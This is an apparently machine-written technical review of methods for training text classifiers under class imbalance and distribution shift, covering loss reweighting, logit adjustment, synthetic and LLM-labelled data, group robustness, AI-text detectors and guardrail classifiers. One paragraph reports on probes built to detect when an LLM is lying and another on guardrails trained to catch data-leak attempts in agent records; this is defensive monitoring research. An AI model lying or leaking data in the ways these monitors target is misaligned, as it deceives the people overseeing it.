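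**Generative classification** is worth testing when errors on a small group matter more than overall accuracy, there are only a few classes, and balancing the training data has not helped enough. The model runs once per class, so CLINC150 would take 150 runs per request.

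## Training when some classes have few examples

An adapter was worth training with about 500 labels, but that total covers all classes. If 1% of the labelled texts are positive, only about five of the 500 are positive examples. A classifier trained on such data usually scores the rare class too low, and it may also fail to learn what the class looks like. Developers can correct low scores after training, but if the model hasn't learned the class, they need more data or a different way of training.

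### What cross-entropy learns from skewed labels

Training for most fine-tuned classifiers and probes minimizes the average cross-entropy loss over all training texts. For one text, this loss is −log p, where p is the score of the correct class. The average is lowest when the scores equal the posterior p(y | x) of the training data. By Bayes' theorem, that posterior depends on the training prior, so even a perfectly trained classifier gives a class lower scores because it was rare in training.

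The formula for a training step shows how this happens. The last layer computes a number for each class c, its logit, as w(c)·h + b(c), and each step moves w(c) in the direction

Σ (1 − p(c)) h over texts of class c − Σ p(c) h over all other texts.

During training, texts of class c push that class's logit up, and all other texts push it down. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, calculate the first training step under the simplifying assumption that all classes have equal scores and all texts have the same vector h. The step for class c is then proportional to C × n(c) − N, where C is the number of classes, n(c) is the number of texts in class c and N is the total number of texts.

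If a model starts by giving ten classes equal probability and trains on 1,000 texts, the logit of a class with 500 texts gets a total push of 450 up and 50 down, while that of a class with 10 texts gets 9 up and 99 down. The rare class's logit therefore falls on every text, including its own. Because the model does not yet distinguish between the texts, it can learn only the class frequencies at this stage.

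The upward pushes on the positive class's score are also noisy, because they come from so few texts. Training usually uses small batches. If 1% of texts are positive and each batch has eight texts, about 92% of batches contain no positives. Nearly all the others contain just one, so the peculiarities of that text determine the direction of the push.

Zhu and colleagues measured recall on ImageNet-LT, an image dataset with a few common classes and many rare ones. Recall for the common classes was high on both training and test images. Recall for the rare classes was lower on training images and fell to nearly half that on test images. The model had underfitted the rare classes and also generalised badly from the examples it did fit.

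### A misplaced boundary or a poor representation

Suppose 1% of the training texts are positive and a new text scores 0.05, five times the base rate. The prior-ratio rule adjusts this score to what it would be if both classes were equally common. The positive class gets 0.05 × 0.50/0.01 = 2.50 and the negative class gets 0.95 × 0.50/0.99 = 0.48, so the adjusted score is 2.50/2.98 = 0.84. The text is much more typical of positives than of negatives, and a threshold of 0.5 on the original score labels it negative only because positives are rare.

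Moving the decision threshold fixes this without retraining. A threshold of 0.5 on the converted scores flags the same texts as a threshold of 0.01 on the original ones. But if positives also make up 1% of texts in use, the text still has only a 5% chance of being positive, so 19 of every 20 flags on texts like it would be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed positive does.

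If a model can't rank positives above negatives, changing the threshold won't help, and the model has to learn better features. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) reports a likely example. On tasks where as few as 4% of the training examples were positive, LLMs fine-tuned to make predictions from database records usually reached very high accuracy but a rather low AUROC.

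When recall for a rare class is low, developers can check how well the classifier ranks examples of that class above the rest on held-out data. A high AUROC points to a misplaced boundary, and a low one points to a poor representation.

Fine-tuning can also hide knowledge that the model still has. *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. After fine-tuning on imbalanced images, the models recognised more of the rare classes when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. Training an adapter instead of the full model gave the same result. Five labelled images per rare class were enough to choose a good prompt. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a text classifier, though it would take little effort.

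### Resampling, weighting, focal loss and logit adjustment

**Resampling** changes how often each class appears in training. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, undersampling to equal classes discards 98% of the data, leaving 200 texts. Oversampling to equal classes keeps all the data but repeats each positive 99 times as often as each negative, so the model may memorise the positives.

**Class weighting** multiplies each text's loss by a weight that depends on its class:

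loss = −w(y) log p(y), usually with w(y) = 1/π(y),

where π(y) is the share of class y in the training data. On average this has the same effect as oversampling. The loss is lowest when each class's score is proportional to w(y) × p(y | x), which is again the posterior for equal class frequencies.

Weighting does little if the model can fit the training data perfectly. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) points out that a solution with zero loss on every text still has zero loss after any reweighting. Probes often fit their training data perfectly, because a probe that reads thousands of activations can separate a few hundred examples whatever their labels. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) notes that, when retraining only the last layer of a large model that fits the training data perfectly, only undersampling and a type of classifier that leaves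 a larger margin around the rare class had previously improved accuracy on rare classes.

**Focal loss** reduces the weight of texts that the model already classifies well:

loss = −α (1 − p)^γ log p,

where p is the score of the correct class, γ is often 2, and α is an optional class weight. Under plain cross-entropy, a text with p = 0.1 has 22 times the loss of a text with p = 0.9. With γ = 2, it has about 1,770 times the loss. Without α, the formula contains no class frequencies, so rare classes benefit only if they contain more hard texts. Zhu and colleagues note that common classes also contain many hard examples, which limits the benefit.

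**Logit adjustment** uses the class frequencies directly. After ordinary training, one picks the class with the highest value of

f(y) − τ log π(y),

where f(y) is the logit and τ sets the strength. With τ = 1, this is the prior-ratio rule for equal class frequencies. The alternative is to build the adjustment into the loss:

loss = log [1 + Σ (π(y′)/π(y))^τ × exp(f(y′) − f(y))],

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes y′. With 1% positives and τ = 1, the factor in front of the exponential is 99 for a positive text and 1/99 for a negative one. The model must therefore separate a positive text from the negative class by a much wider margin before the loss becomes small. Menon and colleagues expect both versions to give the same result when training has a single best solution, as it does for a simple linear probe. In a deep network, the adjusted loss can lead to different features.

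The table shows the score each method would give a text with a true 5% chance of being positive, if the classifier were trained on unlimited data with 1% positives and fitted it perfectly.

| Method | What it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | nothing | 0.05 |
| Resampling to equal classes | how often each text appears | 0.84 |
| Class weights of 1/π | how much each text counts | 0.84 |
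| Focal loss with γ = 2 and no class weights | how much easy texts count | 0.25 |
| Logit adjustment in training, τ = 1 | the logits inside the loss | 0.84 |
| Logit adjustment after training, τ = 1 | only the decision | 0.05, adjusted to 0.84 |

A score of 0.84 that is correct when both classes are equally common is 17 times too high for a service where 1% of texts are positive. The prior-ratio rule can correct it to 0.05. The rule can't correct the distortion from focal loss, whatever class frequencies it uses, because focal loss pulls scores towards 0.5. A true chance of 95% gets a score of 0.75, while 50% stays at 0.50. In this ideal two-class case, focal loss therefore makes the scores underconfident but changes no decision at a threshold of 0.5.

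The other methods do change decisions, but in the ideal case they only reduce missed positives by adding false alarms, as a lower threshold would. A method improves the classifier itself only if recall rises at the same false-positive rate. The fair comparison is with a classifier trained without the method but with an adjusted threshold, and many experiments omit this comparison.

Adjusting logits after training takes the least compute and keeps the original scores. Like any use of the prior-ratio rule, it needs calibrated scores, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses. Menon and colleagues suggest calibrating first or tuning τ, the strength of the adjustment. Zhu and colleagues varied this strength in the loss, and on most of their image datasets a value other than 1 gave the best average recall.

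The class frequencies in the formula can also be wrong for a given model, because a model does not always learn the prior of its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the learned prior by averaging the model's predictions, and uses that estimate in place of the class frequencies. This improved twelve image classifiers by 0.2 to 1.7 points, including several whose training had already compensated for imbalance.

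Adjusting for class frequency cannot fix every problem caused by having few examples. The adjustment assumes pure label shift, meaning that only the class frequencies differ between the training and test data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that a handful of examples rarely covers a class well enough for this assumption to hold. If a class for complaints has five training examples and all are about an outage, the classifier may not learn to recognize complaints about fees.

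### How much the remedies help on text

On moderately sized datasets, the classical remedies bring small gains. Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Meta Learning for Class Imbalance Adaptation*, fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a small encoder, on two sets of tweets about disasters and on SST-5, which contains movie reviews rated on a five-point scale. The table shows the ratio of the largest class to the smallest and the macro-F1 in percent, averaged over three runs.

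| Training method | Hurricane Irma, ratio 19 | Cyclone Idai, ratio 98 | SST-5, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 70.0 | 61.3 | 55.6 |
| Focal loss | 70.7 | 63.5 | 55.9 |
| Class weights | 72.7 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| HAMR | 73.4 | 65.7 | 57.0 |

Rao and colleagues propose HAMR, in which a small second network learns to weight each training text so that the resulting update lowers the loss on a balanced validation set. HAMR also samples hard texts and their nearest neighbours more often. It performed best on all three datasets, but simple class weights achieved at least half of its gain on each.

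The simple remedies do not always rank in the same order. With ModernBERT, another encoder, focal loss scored 65.4 on the cyclone tweets and class weights scored 60.7. The study also did not include a plain classifier with adjusted logits, so some of these gains might have been possible without retraining.

Weighting can make a classifier much worse when the dataset is very small. Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026) used 938 sentences in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*. There are nine labels (eight emotions and "neutral"), and a sentence can have several. Joy occurs in 371 sentences, anger in 27 and fear in 24. The table gives results for RoBERTa-large, an encoder, in ten-fold cross-validation. Precision and recall are averages over the labels, while micro-F1 pools all decisions, so common labels dominate it.

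| Training method | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.410 | 0.390 | 0.387 | 0.697 |
| Higher weight on positives | 0.242 | 0.527 | 0.303 | 0.443 |
| Class weights | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.185 | 0.476 |
| Focal loss | 0.396 | 0.728 | 0.462 | 0.553 |
| Best undersampling | 0.421 | 0.396 | 0.394 | 0.699 |
| 100 synthetic texts per emotion | 0.614 | 0.551 | 0.560 | 0.726 |
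| Synthetic texts and higher weight on positives | 0.566 | 0.698 | 0.591 | 0.700 |

Giving positives more weight raised scores so much that an average of 3.15 labels per sentence crossed the threshold, compared with a true average of 1.15. Class weights, in a different version of the loss, lowered scores until the classifier mostly fell back on a single guess. Focal loss raised recall a great deal with almost the same average precision, but micro-F1 fell, which means the classifier did worse on the common emotions.

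Part of this damage came from the thresholds, and recalibration might have repaired it. The plain classifier's failure on rare emotions looks more serious. It never correctly predicted anger, fear or surprise, so each had an F1 of zero. Motger and colleagues found that using a separate classifier for each emotion avoided this complete failure and was less sensitive to most changes in the loss.

### Synthetic texts for rare classes

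When a model has too few examples to learn from, one option is to generate more. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compares eleven ways of adding training texts on seven English datasets. The datasets have 2 to 28 classes, and the largest class in each is between 1.1 and 528 times the size of the smallest. Inoshita trained DistilBERT, a small encoder, on 5,000 real texts plus about 5,000 added ones, and repeated every combination with five random seeds.

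The four classical methods are swapping or deleting words, inserting random punctuation, translating a text into German and back, and EmbSMOTE. EmbSMOTE picks a point between the embeddings (numerical vectors) of two texts from the same class and returns the real training text nearest to that point. The other methods ask an LLM for paraphrases or new examples. CIEGAD, the most elaborate of the established ones, groups each class into clusters, requests texts within and around them, and has an LLM reject poor results.

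On the three balanced datasets, the choice of method hardly mattered. The table shows macro-F1 on the four imbalanced ones. The LLM was Llama-3.1-8B except in the last row.

| Added texts | Emo, ratio 9 | TREC, ratio 16 | GoEmotions-13, ratio 16 | GoEmotions-28, ratio 528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.903 | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| Random punctuation | 0.869 | 0.954 | 0.596 | 0.284 |
| EmbSMOTE | 0.860 | 0.958 | 0.597 | 0.292 |
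| LLM paraphrases | 0.823 | 0.948 | 0.557 | 0.237 |
| CIEGAD | 0.821 | 0.955 | 0.521 | 0.229 |
| CIEGAD with Qwen3-8B | 0.826 | 0.946 | 0.545 | 0.281 |

Across all seven datasets, the six established LLM methods lost to EmbSMOTE in 24 of 42 comparisons, tied in 16 and won two. Inoshita concludes that added texts help when they stay within the region of their class, and that variety alone does not help. EmbSMOTE fits this explanation well because it returns only real texts with their real labels, and about 40% of its texts were repeats. The generated texts tended to differ from the originals in length, and many lay outside the training data in plots of the embeddings.

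The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Inoshita measured properties such as length, vocabulary and the share of unique texts, but not how many generated texts belonged to their intended class. Methods whose added texts used a broader vocabulary did tend to have a higher macro-F1.

The gain over adding no data is also hard to interpret. Every classifier made three passes through its data, so doubling the data doubled the number of training steps. EmbSMOTE adds no new sentences and random punctuation adds no new words, yet both raised macro-F1 on GoEmotions-28 by more than half. The benchmark did not include a classifier trained for six passes on the original data, which might have closed much of the gap.

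None of the classical methods worked on the rarest classes. In GoEmotions-28, the smallest classes had as few as three training texts. Every classical method had an F1 of zero in all five runs on six classes, including grief, pride and relief. CIEGAD and one experimental LLM method sometimes reached an F1 of 0.07 to 0.33 on one or more of these six. The classical methods' advantage came from classes with 20 to 250 examples, which have enough real texts for repeating them to help.

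Generation does relatively better when there is less training data. On GoEmotions-13, CIEGAD scored slightly higher than EmbSMOTE with 500 or 1,000 training texts (0.200 against 0.184 at 1,000), though the differences were within the spread between runs. With 5,000 texts, CIEGAD scored 0.076 lower than EmbSMOTE.

The benchmark covers only 8B generators and one small classifier. Inoshita describes the classifier as fine-tuned in the method but as frozen in the limitations. The difference matters because added texts can't improve the features of a frozen encoder. The reported learning rate and number of training passes suggest fine-tuning. The results also depend on the generator. Replacing Llama with the newer Qwen3-8B cut CIEGAD's deficit on GoEmotions-28 from 0.063 to 0.011, which is no longer statistically significant.

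Motger and colleagues had much more success with a stronger generator. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the annotation guidelines and real examples, and asked it for reviews that express a given emotion. Three people labelled 100 of the results, and their majority vote matched the intended labels with an F1 of 0.945. Adding 100 such reviews per emotion and giving positives more weight raised the classifier's F1 from zero to 0.50 for anger, 0.41 for fear and 0.35 for surprise, without lowering it for the common emotions. The same weighting had made results worse without the synthetic reviews.

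The two studies are compatible. Motger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 real sentences, a range where Inoshita's results also lean towards generation, and they used a far better generator. Extra training steps may also explain part of their gain. Most of the improvement came from the first 50 reviews per emotion, so a developer can test the idea with that many before generating thousands.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, prompted with guidelines and a few examples, scored higher than the best of these trained classifiers, with a macro-F1 of 0.642 on the app reviews. It didn't have to learn the anger class from 27 sentences, but it took up to a thousand times as long per sentence.

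### Fine-tuning decoder models on imbalanced labels

Like the encoders in the experiments so far, decoder models, which generate text, tend to over-predict the most common class. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, researchers rated reports of cyber threats as high, medium or low, and 68% of the 1,136 training reports were rated low. Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2026) tuned eight LLMs on these labels with adapters and found that the models gave the most common level in over 90% of test cases. Undersampling to equal class sizes raised macro-F1, even though it left at most 333 training reports.

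Oversampling has worked less well. *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025) tuned small decoder models with adapters to predict health measures such as fatigue using data from wearable devices. After oversampling, accuracy on fatigue fell from 63.2% to 0.7% for Qwen2-1.5B and from 49.1% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. *HealthSLM-Bench* attributes this to oversampling amplifying noise in the rare classes. Some loss of accuracy is normal when a classifier stops favouring the common class, but 0.7% is so low that training probably failed.

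Rao and colleagues tested three decoders with 4 to 8 billion weights. On the classification datasets, HAMR scored 0.1 to 6.8 points higher in macro-F1 than a method that relabels some common-class texts as rare ones. They did not report results for the same decoders without any remedy, so it is unclear whether either method helped. The decoders performed about as well as the encoder, which suggests that using a larger model does not solve the problem of imbalance.

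There is little evidence that the classical remedies for class imbalance help decoders on text. Undersampling clearly helped in one case, oversampling failed badly in two, and there is no direct test of logit adjustment on a fine-tuned decoder. Logit adjustment is still worth trying first if the model returns a score for each class, because it needs no second training run and can't make training collapse.

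### Different results from the same settings

Fine-tuning results vary between runs, which can also make a comparison of remedies misleading. Bui, Yao and Wang (2026), in *GRAIN*, trained each model ten times, changing only the random seed. The table shows mean accuracy and standard deviation in percent. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and PubMedQA asks questions about medical research.

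| Model | Task | Plain fine-tuning | With focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | RTE | 76.2 ± 15.4 | 77.3 ± 1.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | BoolQ | 83.2 ± 7.4 | 81.2 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RTE | 79.5 ± 1.8 | 49.4 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BoolQ | 74.0 ± 3.9 | 62.2 ± 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B with an adapter | PubMedQA | 72.6 ± 0.5 | 71.6 ± 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B with an adapter | PubMedQA | 46.1 ± 19.0 | 20.6 ± 8.4 |

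Large standard deviations usually mean that some runs collapsed while others went well. One RoBERTa run on RTE reached 84.5% and another 52.7%, about as good as guessing. With focal loss, Llama had exactly the same accuracy on BoolQ in all ten runs, which is what happens when a model gives the more common answer to every question. Focal loss made RoBERTa more stable on these two tasks, but it can fail completely on a model where plain fine-tuning works.

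Bui and colleagues attribute the collapses to gradients that cancel each other out. They split each batch into two random groups and compared the directions in which the groups pushed the weights. The groups pushed in opposing directions, and the weights moved little overall, in 43% of the steps of the failed RoBERTa run and 12% of the steps of the successful one. Their remedy, GRAIN, replaces the average of the groups' gradients with a combination that conflicts with none of them, and no GRAIN run collapsed. The text datasets were only mildly imbalanced, however. On severely imbalanced image data, focal loss collapsed in three of eight settings and plain fine-tuning in none.

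Rare classes make such variation harder to notice, because accuracy barely changes when a classifier stops predicting a class that makes up 1% of the texts. They also make measurements noisier. Motger and colleagues had 24 fear sentences, so each of their ten test folds contained two or three. A 2-point gain in a single run is therefore no reason to prefer one loss function over another, and developers should compare the rare class's F1 over several seeds.

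### Labels written by an LLM

Another way to get more examples is to collect real texts and have an LLM label them. This avoids unnatural texts, but the labels can be wrong, and mistakes do the most harm in rare classes. Suppose 2% of texts are positive, and the LLM labels 80% of positives correctly but also labels 5% of negatives as positive. Of 10,000 texts, it would label 160 positives and 490 negatives as positive. About three quarters of the training examples labeled positive would then be negatives, even though about 95% of all labels would be right.

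Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa-base on human labels and on labels from two Qwen2.5 models prompted with three examples. Of their four datasets, Manifestos (political stances) and Toxic (hateful and offensive tweets) are imbalanced. The table shows averages over five runs, in percent. The last column gives the share of test texts that got the same label in all five runs.

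| Dataset | Labels from | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Same label in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos | people | 83.6 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| Manifestos | Qwen2.5, 3B | 66.0 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Manifestos | Qwen2.5, 7B | 71.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 |
| Toxic | people | 91.1 | 75.2 | 88.5 |
| Toxic | Qwen2.5, 3B | 86.9 | 65.2 | 47.4 |
| Toxic | Qwen2.5, 7B | 83.9 | 56.5 | 77.5 |

On Toxic, training on labels from the 7B model lowered accuracy by 7 points but macro-F1 by 19. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the LLM and the classifier trained on its labels did worse on the rare classes. On IMDB, a balanced set of movie reviews, labels from the same model led to a drop of less than one point.

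More labels of the same kind would not solve this. Lu and Smith split the classifier's expected error into two parts: the distance between the true posterior and the LLM's labelling, and the error in learning that labelling from a finite sample. More data reduces only the second part, so the classifier reproduces the LLM's mistakes more closely.

They also tried replacing the least reliable labels with human ones. Choosing texts by the LLM's uncertainty helped little, raising macro-F1 on Toxic only to 61.4. Choosing texts whose label changed when the examples in the prompt changed worked much better. Macro-F1 reached 74.1 on Toxic and 78.0 on Manifestos, close to the results with human labels only. That approach needs several LLM calls per text, and on Toxic the predictions still varied between runs about as much as before.

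Both annotators are small by current standards, and a stronger LLM should make fewer mistakes. But because positives are rare, even a false-positive rate of 1% would make 98 of the 258 positive labels in the example wrong. A person could check those 258 texts with far less work than labelling all 10,000, but would not find the 40 positives that the LLM missed.

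## Making a classifier hold up on new kinds of text

A classifier trained on plenty of examples of every class can still fail on texts from a new source if it has learned a shortcut. Methods for addressing this differ in what the developer has to supply. Some need a group label for each training text, some need training data from varied sources, and some need a few labelled texts from the new source. The least demanding methods only change how a probe reads the LLM's internal activations.

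### Training for the worst group

Suppose a moderation team trains a classifier on 1,000 comments, half of them toxic, and most of the toxic ones happen to mention a religion.

| | Mentions a religion | Does not mention one |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 475 | 25 |
| Harmless | 25 | 475 |

The rule "comments that mention a religion are toxic" is right for 950 of the 1,000 comments but always wrong in the two small groups. Suppose a second rule, which looks for insults, is right for 90% of the comments in every group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it favours the religion rule, which has an error rate of 5%, over the insult rule, which has an error rate of 10%. On a forum about religion, the religion rule would flag nearly every harmless comment.

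Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

max over groups g of [Σ loss over the texts in g / n(g)],

where n(g) is the number of training texts in group g. Using error rates as the loss, the religion rule now scores 100% and the insult rule 10%, so training favours the insult rule. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, each group has a weight, and training keeps raising the weights of the groups with the highest loss.

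Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes that group DRO needs a group label for every training text and can overfit small groups. A large network can memorise the 50 exceptions, so its worst-group training loss falls almost to zero, but it still applies the religion rule to new comments. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the same warning.

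*Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids labelling the groups in the training data. The developer trains a first model as usual, collects the training texts it gets wrong, and gives those texts more weight when training a second model. If the first model follows the religion rule, its errors are the 50 exceptions. With a weight of 19 each, they count as much as the other 950 comments together, so the religion rule is right for only half of the total weight. Group labels are still useful for a small validation set.

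Giving extra weight to the comments the first model gets wrong only works if those errors are informative. Mislabelled comments also get extra weight, because the first model tends to get them wrong. If the first model makes hardly any training errors, there is almost nothing to reweight.

Last-layer retraining assumes that the network has already learned the right features and that only its last layer relies too much on the shortcut. The developer trains the whole network as usual, freezes everything below the last layer, and fits a new last layer on held-out texts. In the original version, deep feature reweighting, the held-out set contains equal numbers of texts from each group. With 25 comments per group, only 100 comments need group labels. The religion rule is right for 50 of them and the insult rule for 90.

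Later studies reported gains even when the held-out set was as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their text experiments used BERT on CivilComments and on MultiNLI, where a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They kept the amount of data fixed and varied the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the large ones, separately for the training and held-out sets.

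Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set had better group balance than the training data. On CivilComments, the retrained model's worst-group accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a model trained from the start on equally balanced data. So the benefit seems to come from the balance, and retraining one layer gets it with little compute. Balancing only the classes can also help, because it partly balances the groups.

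Last-layer retraining did worse on MultiNLI. When the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, ordinary training beat every version of last-layer retraining, and making the groups equal in size lowered worst-group accuracy. Hill and colleagues explain that training on MultiNLI works best when the large groups still outnumber the small ones.

Group methods also protect only against shortcuts that the developer has identified. The usual groups for MultiNLI depend on negation words, which are most common in contradictions. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches for shortcuts in text classifiers, found ten in this dataset. The strongest was word overlap between the two sentences, and removing it lowered the probability of "follows" by 11 to 15 points, depending on how overlap was defined. Balancing the data by negation would leave the overlap shortcut in place.

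No weighting scheme can help if a group has no examples, which may be one reason Fomin's seven remedies failed on a pool with many single-class datasets. All the text experiments above used BERT or similar small encoders, so they are weak evidence of how these methods would work on larger LLMs.

### Training on more varied sources

A developer who can't name the shortcut can collect data from more places and hope that the shortcut fails in some of them. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, tested this on detectors of machine-written text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on four benchmarks:

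- IntelLabs, with peer reviews by people and five LLMs;
- MAGE, with ten kinds of text and 27 LLMs;
- FAID, with student theses and paper abstracts and four families of LLMs;
- MIRAGE, with five kinds of text and 17 LLMs, but only 1,000 training texts.

When trained and tested on the same benchmark, this plain classifier generally matched or beat the detectors specialists had designed for that benchmark. On peer reviews written by GPT-4o, its recall was 100% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 63.5% for the benchmark's own detector. The next table shows the results when Shen and colleagues trained on one benchmark and tested on another. Each cell gives recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, with AUROC in brackets.

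| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 0.999 (1.000) | 0.034 (0.533) | 0.340 (0.785) | 0.262 (0.752) |
| MAGE | 0.529 (0.931) | 0.801 (0.982) | 0.038 (0.718) | 0.242 (0.787) |
| FAID | 0.832 (0.949) | 0.035 (0.551) | 0.924 (0.997) | 0.375 (0.828) |
| MIRAGE | 0.891 (0.995) | 0.119 (0.605) | 0.042 (0.920) | 0.784 (0.976) |

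The detectors' recall averages 0.88 when the training and test data come from the same benchmark and 0.31 when they come from different benchmarks. AUROC is a poor guide to which detectors would be usable. On FAID, the detector trained on MIRAGE has an AUROC of 0.920 but catches only 4% of machine-written texts, while the one trained on IntelLabs has a lower AUROC, 0.785, but catches 34%.

Training on several benchmarks did not ensure that a detector worked well on a new one. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three of the four benchmarks, mixing the data in several ways, and tested them on the fourth. On MIRAGE, the best pooled detector had an AUROC of 0.868, up from 0.828 for the best detector trained on a single benchmark. On FAID, the best pooled detector reached only 0.828, while the best single-benchmark detector reached 0.920. On MAGE, the best pooled detector reached 0.610,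 below the 0.725 of a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, although the OpenAI detector had an advantage because some of MAGE's texts come from models of that period.

Adding training data that targets a known shortcut looks more promising. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined probes that detect whether an LLM is lying. Some earlier probes seemed not to distinguish telling the truth from following instructions, since the two usually go together in training data. A new probe trained on examples where they conflict had an AUROC of 0.98 on a test with personas that contradict the facts, while most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. Kramár and colleagues improved a probe's performance on long prompts by adding long prompts to its training data.

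In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) varied the format of the training texts. Most guardrail classifiers learn from prompts and responses, but an attempt to leak private data can also appear in a long conversation or in an agent's tool calls. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and used an LLM to rewrite each one as a conversation, a record of one AI agent and a record of several agents working together. With the original prompts and responses, this gave up to five views of each case. They then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small released guardrail, with three losses.

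The first is ordinary cross-entropy. The second, a contrastive loss, pulls together the vectors that the model computes for different views of the same case. If z(i) is the vector for view i, scaled to length one, and j is another view of the same case with the same label, the loss is

−log [exp(z(i)·z(j)/τ) / Σ exp(z(i)·z(a)/τ)],

where the sum runs over the other views a in the batch that count as valid comparisons, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The loss is small when the views of one case lie close together and far from the rest. The label condition matters because a harmful prompt can have a harmless response.

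For the third loss, Pham and colleagues take each view and calculate the average probability that the model gives the correct label on the other views of the same case. The loss penalises the model if its confidence on that view differs from the average by more than a margin, and it penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

They tested the resulting classifier on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. ATBench contains agent records in a different layout, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench require the classifier to judge text against a written policy. The table shows F1 in percent and calibration error in points, with the error averaged over the three benchmarks.

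| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 43.4 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 7.9 |
| UniGuard without the contrastive loss | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 8.4 |
| UniGuard without the calibration loss | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 30.0 |
| UniGuard without either | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 | – |

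UniGuard's average F1 is 45 points higher than that of the model it started from. About 32 of those points remain when both extra losses are removed, so most of the gain comes from fine-tuning on the varied views and from the new classification layer. The calibration loss reduced calibration error more than temperature scaling, a standard correction applied after training, which left an average error of 18.5 points.

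The gains in F1 are harder to interpret than the calibration results. An F1 of 4.3 means that the original guardrail missed almost every violation, and a lower threshold might have caught some of them without any training. A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 on a test set that is half unsafe, and the main results don't include precision or recall.

Scores on eight older tests of prompts and responses changed by no more than about one point, so the training did not damage what the guardrail already did well. Pham and colleagues limit their claim to new formats. A thousand cases, rewritten by an LLM, can't cover new kinds of harm or all the ways real agents behave.

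### Adapting with a few labels from the target

Shen and colleagues also ran a milder test within MAGE, training on nine of its ten domains (kinds of text) and testing on the tenth. The same LLMs wrote texts in every domain, so the test texts differed from the training texts mainly in topic and style. Average AUROC was 0.934, but average recall at a false-positive rate of 1% was only 0.588.

A worse problem is that the detector was often wrong even when its scores were near 0 or 1. Over the ten tests, it scored 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written texts. It gave 99.4% of them a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of those near-certain answers were right. Almost all the near-certain errors were human-written texts with a score of at least 0.95 for "machine-written". There were 3,019 of these, or 60.4% of the human-written texts. If 10% of texts were machine-written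 and the detector flagged every score of at least 0.95, precision would be about 16% at best.

AUROC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every human text scored 0.96 and every machine-written text scored 0.99, AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.95 would flag every human text. AUROC also weights all false-positive rates equally, so the range below 1%, where such a detector would have to operate, contributes at most 0.01 to the total.

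Recall at a 1% false-positive rate shows poor ranking in that range, but it does not show that the scores are inflated. This is because Shen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each held-out domain, using that domain's test texts, so that only 1% of the human-written ones were flagged. A user who kept a threshold of 0.95 would wrongly flag 60% of the human-written texts.

To improve the detector, they first used ten labelled texts per class from the target domain. With so few texts, the starting point matters a great deal, so they trained one with first-order MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). Only an adapter and the classification layer change, and the adapter is about 0.7% of the model's size. Let θ stand for these weights. Training repeats four steps 2,000 times:

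1. Pick several source domains and draw ten labelled texts per class from each.
2. For each domain, start from θ and take three gradient steps on its texts, which gives adapted weights θ′.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at θ′ on 16 other texts per class from the same domain.
4. Average these gradients over the domains and use the average to update θ.

Training is thus meant to produce a θ that can be fitted to a new domain in three steps. Adapting to the target domain uses the same three-step procedure on its 20 labelled texts.

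Their second method combines the original and adapted detectors. If p is the original detector's score for a text and a is the adapted detector's score, the new score is

w × p + (1 − w) × a, where w = 2 × |p − 0.5|.

The original score counts more when it is close to 0 or 1. The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of 1% on each held-out domain.

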